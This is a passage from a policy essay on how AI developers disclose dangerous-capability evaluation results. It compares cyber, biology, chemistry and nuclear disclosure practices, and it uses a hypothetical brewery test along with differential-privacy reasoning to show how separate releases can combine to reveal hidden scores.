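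The 96% accuracy in news reports is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the mix of prompts. With equal numbers of harmless and concerning prompts, the same classifier would have been 97.4% accurate. In the example with 100,000 conversations, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

In real use, the classifier raised some false alarms. After events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic found that a further step, summarising several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running, which is encouraging. But Anthropic published no detection rate or false-alarm rate for real conversations. It also didn't specify whether the final figures came from new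 prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier. Reusing prompts would make the results look better than they are.

The figures also measure how well Anthropic's safeguard spots dangerous nuclear questions, not how well Claude can answer them. The project matters for disclosure because it shows that officials can approve the release of precise numbers from work on a classified subject. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it.

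Anthropic has reported less about nuclear risks since then. In 2025, its main danger thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The corresponding thresholds in the September 2026 card cover only chemical and biological weapons, and the card has no section on nuclear tests. When Anthropic summarised its catastrophic-risk findings for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, it again covered chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones. Reflection's report on Beam has no nuclear section either. These documents don't show whether the NNSA is still testing Claude.

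A developer that says nothing about nuclear testing could fix this with one sentence, such as "The NNSA tested this model in August and we have acted on its advice." This is better than silence because readers would know that details are missing and could ask about them. California's SB 53 also counts help with nuclear weapons as a catastrophic risk, so its rule on describing redactions could apply to a nuclear section too.

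### Three developers compared

The table compares what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind columns draw on the Future of Life Institute's comparison, which covers models from 2025, so they may understate what those companies disclose now.

| Field | Anthropic (Opus 4 to Mythos 5.1) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
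| Cyber | Public and private tests; four named tests in September 2026 | Capture-the-flag challenges, five practice-network scenarios and an outside assessment | Public and in-house challenges; the model crossed an early-warning threshold |
| Biology | Automated tests, human trials and expert ratings; some results withheld | Several knowledge and troubleshooting tests, and an outside assessment by SecureBio | Multiple-choice tests and expert questioning |
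| Chemistry | No tests of its own in 2025; expert ratings in 2026 | No separate chemistry test listed | WMDP's chemistry questions |
| Nuclear | NNSA tests with unpublished results in 2025; no section in September 2026 | No test listed | Expert questioning, assessed qualitatively |

All three disclose most about cyber and biology. Their differences on nuclear risk are harder to explain by secrecy law, since it applies to all three. Google DeepMind had experts question its model on nuclear subjects and reported that the model was below its alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks combined. This gives readers very little information about nuclear weapons specifically, though more than no disclosure would.

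### Hazard, habit or law

Defenders of the present differences can point to real differences in hazard. Software flaws can be fixed, so publishing old ones does little harm. A contagious pathogen can kill people far from the original attack, so one leaked detail could be extremely harmful. Nuclear weapons are as destructive, and the governments that know how to build them have good reason not to confirm anyone's guesses. On this view, people in each field have learned from experience how open they can safely be. Security researchers, for instance, adopted disclosure deadlines because secrecy had left users exposed.

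A critic could argue that much of this pattern has little to do with danger. Cyber tests are open partly because hackers have long held public competitions. Chemistry tests are scarce because developers chose to work on biology first, and Anthropic added chemistry ratings within 16 months even though the chemicals had not become more dangerous. Nuclear secrecy covers facts that wouldn't help anyone build a bomb, such as how many questions a test had and when officials ran it. The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is usually obtaining the material, which a model can't supply, so publishing a model's total score on a nuclear evaluation might be less hazardous than publishing biology scores, which developers already do.

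Companies can also change their own disclosure practices. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form, lists the scope of redactions among the recent changes to the company's safety policy. Companies cannot change the Atomic Energy Act, so any further openness about nuclear tests has to come from the government. The NNSA is well placed to publish an attestation stating which models it tested, how many questions it used and how the models compared with its own experts.

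Both views are partly right, but the critic's is stronger on harmless details. The hazard explains why developers hide an answer key in biology and publish one for Cybench, but not why error bars are missing, thresholds are unstated or a nuclear section has disappeared. For dangerous details, the field is only a rough guide to what is safe to publish, because a biological weakness such as a flaw in DNA screening can be fixed, while a cyber weakness in an old hospital machine may never be. Evaluators would do better to ask of each fact whether anyone can fix the weakness it reveals, how long that will take, and what else an attacker would need.

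| Field | Usually published | Usually withheld | Main legal constraints | How fast a disclosed fact stops being dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Whole tests based on old challenges and fixed flaws; success rates | Unfixed flaws, new exploits, private challenges, official practice networks | Computer-crime laws punish break-ins more than publication; some export controls; disclosure deadlines are mostly voluntary | Weeks to months after a patch, but much longer for equipment that nobody updates |
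| Biology | Scores, baselines, some thresholds, filtered or harmless questions | Dangerous questions and answers, marking schemes, some results, government findings | The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons, not test questions; some export controls | Usually not for many years, except where a treatment or better screening removes the danger |
| Chemistry | WMDP scores, a few expert ratings | Production details, experts' questions; often there is no test to report | Treaty schedules, which are public, and export controls on some know-how | The chemistry stays true, but controls on ingredients limit its use |
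| Nuclear | At most a general conclusion; accuracy figures for one classifier | Questions, answers, scores, often whether a test took place | The Atomic Energy Act makes much weapons information secret from its creation | Very slowly, and it stays secret until the government declassifies it |

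## How separate disclosures add up

A saboteur can read everything published about a test, so the safety of a new disclosure depends on what is already public. Two facts that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined.

### The US rule on compilations

Governments faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the main US rules for classifying information, lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that qualifies for classification and that no single fact reveals.

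A version of the rule also applies to nuclear secrets. *Classification by association or compilation*, in the current Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), distinguishes an association, where two facts together reveal a secret, from a compilation, where many facts together gain some extra value, such as completeness. For the brewery test, matching the theme name "infection" to a score of 85% would be an association, and a complete list of the five themes would be a compilation.

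The executive order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned, so it rarely applies to a private company's test, but it could apply to a government test. A 2026 White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities.

*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a 1992 article, criticizes the compilation rule on the grounds that if every fact is public, an enemy can compile them without help. On this view, officials made the mistake earlier, when they released the last piece. The article favors what it calls the keystone principle, from US nuclear guidance, which says officials must not split a secret into parts that are all unclassified.

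A 1982 court case shows how hard it is to protect a collection of facts without protecting the individual facts. A reporter asked the US Army for the resource ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Army rules treated any single unit's ratings as unclassified, but the Army refused to release the full list. The trial court ordered the release, partly because different people could have asked for the ratings one unit at a time. An appeals court reversed the decision, but by then the Army had changed its rules to make even a single unit's ratings secret, as the keystone principle recommends. Evaluators can't take back a published fact, so they should decide which piece to withhold before they publish any.

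### How privacy losses add

Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) gives the example of an employer that can ask its health insurer how many of its staff have a certain condition. The answer was 416 yesterday and is 417 today, after one new employee joined. Neither number identifies anyone, but together they show that the new employee has the condition.

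Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. Let M(x) be the noisy answer from a dataset x, and let x′ be the same dataset with one person's record changed. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every possible answer y,

P(M(x) = y) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) = y)

A small ε (epsilon) means that the answer would have been almost as likely whatever that person's record contained. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, proves that if k releases use independent noise, their combined privacy loss is at most the sum of the separate losses:

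ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

The losses add because the probabilities of independent events multiply, and multiplying powers of e adds their exponents. Suppose each release has an ε of 0.5, and the employer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the new employee has the condition. The employer could be at most 62% sure after one release and 92% sure after five. To keep the total for all five at 0.5, the insurer would have to add five times as much noise to each answer. The sum is a worst case, and in one of Steinke's examples, five releases would reach it only 1 time in 32.

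This theorem applies to test questions only by analogy. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* addresses the risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. Differential privacy hides any one record but preserves general patterns, and in a test of hazardous capabilities the general pattern may be the dangerous part. Changing one infection question would barely move the model's 85% score on that theme. A slightly noisy version of the score could therefore satisfy the definition of differential privacy, and a saboteur could still learn from it what to ask the model about.

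Most disclosures about a test also contain no noise. A theme name or a redacted question is an exact statement with no useful value of ε, so evaluators can't add up a budget for them. The harms don't simply add either, because two pieces that are worthless separately may be very valuable together. Steinke and Ullman describe a pair of releases like this. One is a scrambled copy of a dataset that is right only slightly more often than chance. The other is a program that outputs the whole dataset to anyone who submits a good enough guess at it. The program looks safe because nobody could make such a guess unaided, but the scrambled copy is a good enough guess.

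The theorem does apply to one narrow secret, the letters in a hosted test's answer key. Suppose the holder adds Laplace noise with a standard deviation of four marks to each total. Each submission then has an ε of about 0.35. One submission can change the odds between two answers to a question by a factor of at most 1.4, and ten submissions by at most 34.

### Names, scores and examples

Suppose the brewery team publishes the name and score of each theme (34 out of 40 for infection, 21 to 24 for the others), along with one redacted question from each. The infection question reads: "After a brewer cleaned a tank with [REDACTED], the next batch turned sour. Which organism most likely survived?"

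The theme names give a saboteur five subjects to look into, but don't show which ones the model does well on. The scores, without names, show only that one theme stands out. The redacted question shows the style of the test. With all three, the saboteur learns that this model is best at infection and that it would be useful to ask it which organisms survive which cleaning methods.

The team can break this link in several ways, and each has a different cost:

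| What the team publishes | What a saboteur can work out | What a sceptic can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Names, scores and examples, all linked | The model's best subject, and what a question on it looks like | Nothing extra |
| Scores and examples linked by codes, no names | Almost the same, because a question about cleaning a tank reveals its theme | Almost nothing extra |
| Names and examples linked, scores under separate codes | That the model is much better at one theme, but not which | Whether the strong theme is the one that matters most to the threat |
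| Names and examples, no theme scores | The subjects and the style of the questions | Whether the 62% total hides a much higher score |
| Names and scores, no examples | The model's best subject | Whether the questions on it are any good |

The best choice is probably to use separate codes for the scores, like the one Marshall and colleagues used for a theme in BioTIER. The team could also tell an independent brewer which code belongs to which theme, and the brewer could report whether the strong theme changes the conclusion.

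Codes can fail in less obvious ways. If the team lists the codes and themes in the same order, readers will match them. Theme sizes can also reveal which code belongs to which theme. If the test had 60 infection questions and 35 on each of the other themes, a coded score of 85.0% could only belong to infection, because 51 out of 60 is 85.0% and no whole number out of 35 gives that figure. The saboteur could then use the same arithmetic that lets sceptics catch impossible scores. The brewery themes avoid this because they all have 40 questions.

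### Four packages compared

The brewery team could choose between four complete packages:

- **Scores only:** 124 out of 200, with the number of runs, standard error, refusals, novice baseline and threshold.
- **Method and examples:** the same figures, a full description of the test, and one redacted question and one imitation from each theme, but no theme scores.
- **Proxy set:** 200 filtered public questions with answers, the model's score on them, and the partial correlation and prediction error that link public scores to secret ones across 30 models.
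- **Hosted test:** a holder puts the secret questions to outsiders' models, up to ten times each, and returns only the total. The team published a hash of the test beforehand, and an independent brewer attests to having read every question.

The ratings below are the author's judgement, and other evaluators could reasonably set many of them one step higher or lower. A high rating is desirable for checkability but undesirable for leakage.

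| | Scores only | Method and examples | Proxy set | Hosted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Checkability:** recomputing the arithmetic | High: readers have the counts | High: readers have the counts | Medium: readers can recompute the proxy score but not its link to the secret test | High: the holder publishes the counts |
| Judging validity | Low: readers know little beyond the format | Medium: readers know what the questions ask but see few of them | Medium: readers can judge every proxy but no secret question | Medium: one brewer has read every question, but the public hasn't |
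| Rerunning the test | None | None | Medium: anyone can rerun the proxy but not the secret test | High: the holder can repeat it, and the brewer can check the file against the hash |
| Rebuilding it | None | High: outsiders can write a similar test | Medium: the proxies are a pattern, but the most sensitive subjects are missing | Low: outsiders would also need a description |
| **Leakage:** direct content | None | Low: the team has removed the hazardous details | Medium: the public gets 200 checked answers | Low: the questions may reach developers' logs |
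| Attention | Low: only the general subject is public | Medium: the description shows what worries experts | High: the questions map the subject | Low: only the general subject is public |
| Inference | Low: one fixed total reveals little | Medium: readers may guess the redacted words | High: readers may combine public answers into a secret one | Low: ten totals reveal little of the key |
| Choice of model | Medium: readers learn one model's score | Medium: readers learn one model's score | High: anyone can rank models | High: the holder ranks every model it tests |

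No package gets a high validity rating, because a full check would require reading the secret questions. The scores-only package leaks least but is weak evidence, since readers have to take the 124 on trust. The proxy set leaks most, although that matters less if its facts are already in textbooks.

For a dangerous subject, combining the hosted test with the method and examples is probably best. Outsiders could then rerun the original test and also write their own. But the team has to check what these disclosures reveal together. If the holder returned a score for each named theme and the description included an example from each, the team would have recreated the link between subject, score and question.

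The proxy set poses a similar risk. If the team published both scores for each of the 30 models without naming them, readers could recompute the correlation. But anyone could also run the public questions on well-known models and look for matching scores, and each match would reveal a named model's score on the secret test. Publishing only the correlation and the prediction error avoids this, but readers then can't recompute the correlation, so the package gets only a medium rating for arithmetic.

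### Several reports on one test

The subtraction that exposes a single missing theme score also works across successive reports. Suppose the brewery team publishes the total of 124 out of 200. A year later, it decides that the infection questions are too sensitive to count in a public score, so it drops them and reports the same model's result as 90 out of 160. Anyone can work out that the model got 34 of the 40 infection questions right. Similarly, if the team deletes a single question and the result changes from 124 out of 200 to 123 out of 199, the model must have answered that question correctly.

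The team could avoid this by never publishing one model's scores on both versions. Readers would then find it harder to tell whether a later model did better or the test became easier. The team could compromise by replacing many questions at once, across all the themes, and publishing both scores for one older model so that readers can compare the two versions.

Example questions also add up across reports. If each report includes five new questions in redacted form, eight reports will expose 40, or a fifth of the test. Using the same five every time prevents this but gives sceptics no new evidence. It still seems better to reuse them by default and to draw a new random set only when the team replaces a large part of the test.

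The problem is harder when several organisations publish. The developer writes the model report, the holder runs the leaderboard, the independent brewer writes the attestation, and none of them may know what the others plan to release. Differential privacy lets organisations publish without coordinating, because the theorem limits the combined loss. Test disclosures have no such guarantee, so somebody has to coordinate them. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers don't help, because they sort each type of information separately and have no rule for combinations.

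A reasonable solution is for the test's holder to keep a list of everything anyone has published about the test. *Classification of Compilations of Information* gives a useful standard for checking a new release against the list: officials should assume the reader is an expert who knows everything already released on the subject.

Additional sources don't always reveal much more. Marshall and colleagues measured this for models instead of reports. Using six models together, instead of only the most permissive one, raised the number of dangerous prompts answered from 379 to 388. But among leading models with stronger safeguards, using three instead of one raised the number by 9.3%. Combining sources may matter most when each one is fairly restrictive, because there is more left to reveal.

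### When a test retires

Evaluators may retire a test because they have written a better one, its questions have leaked into training data, or models have reached its ceiling. None of these reasons makes the answers harmless. The fact about the wild yeast is still unsafe to publish, though a thermostat flaw may be safe to publish once it has been patched.

US secrecy rules make a similar distinction. Under the order that ISOO publishes, government records of permanent historical value normally lose their classification after 25 years. But agencies may exempt information that would help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction, and key design concepts for such weapons can stay secret after 50 years.

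One argument for publishing a saturated test is that anyone can already get the answers from a model. This is fairly convincing if freely downloadable models answer nearly every question correctly, but weaker if only closely guarded models do. Even in the first case, a saboteur could use the answer key to learn which of the model's answers to trust.

Publication would also have benefits, because outsiders could read the questions, check the file against its old hash and judge whether years of published scores were meaningful. The team could get some of these benefits by publishing only the questions that are now harmless, as long as it told readers that these questions may not represent the rest.

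A partial release can still reveal what earlier reports concealed. Suppose the team publishes all the questions except those on infection, and anyone can download the model it tested. Readers could run the model on the other four themes and match the results to the old coded scores. The remaining score, 85%, would then belong to infection. The team should therefore check a retired test against every earlier report on it before releasing any part, especially if people can still use the models in those reports.
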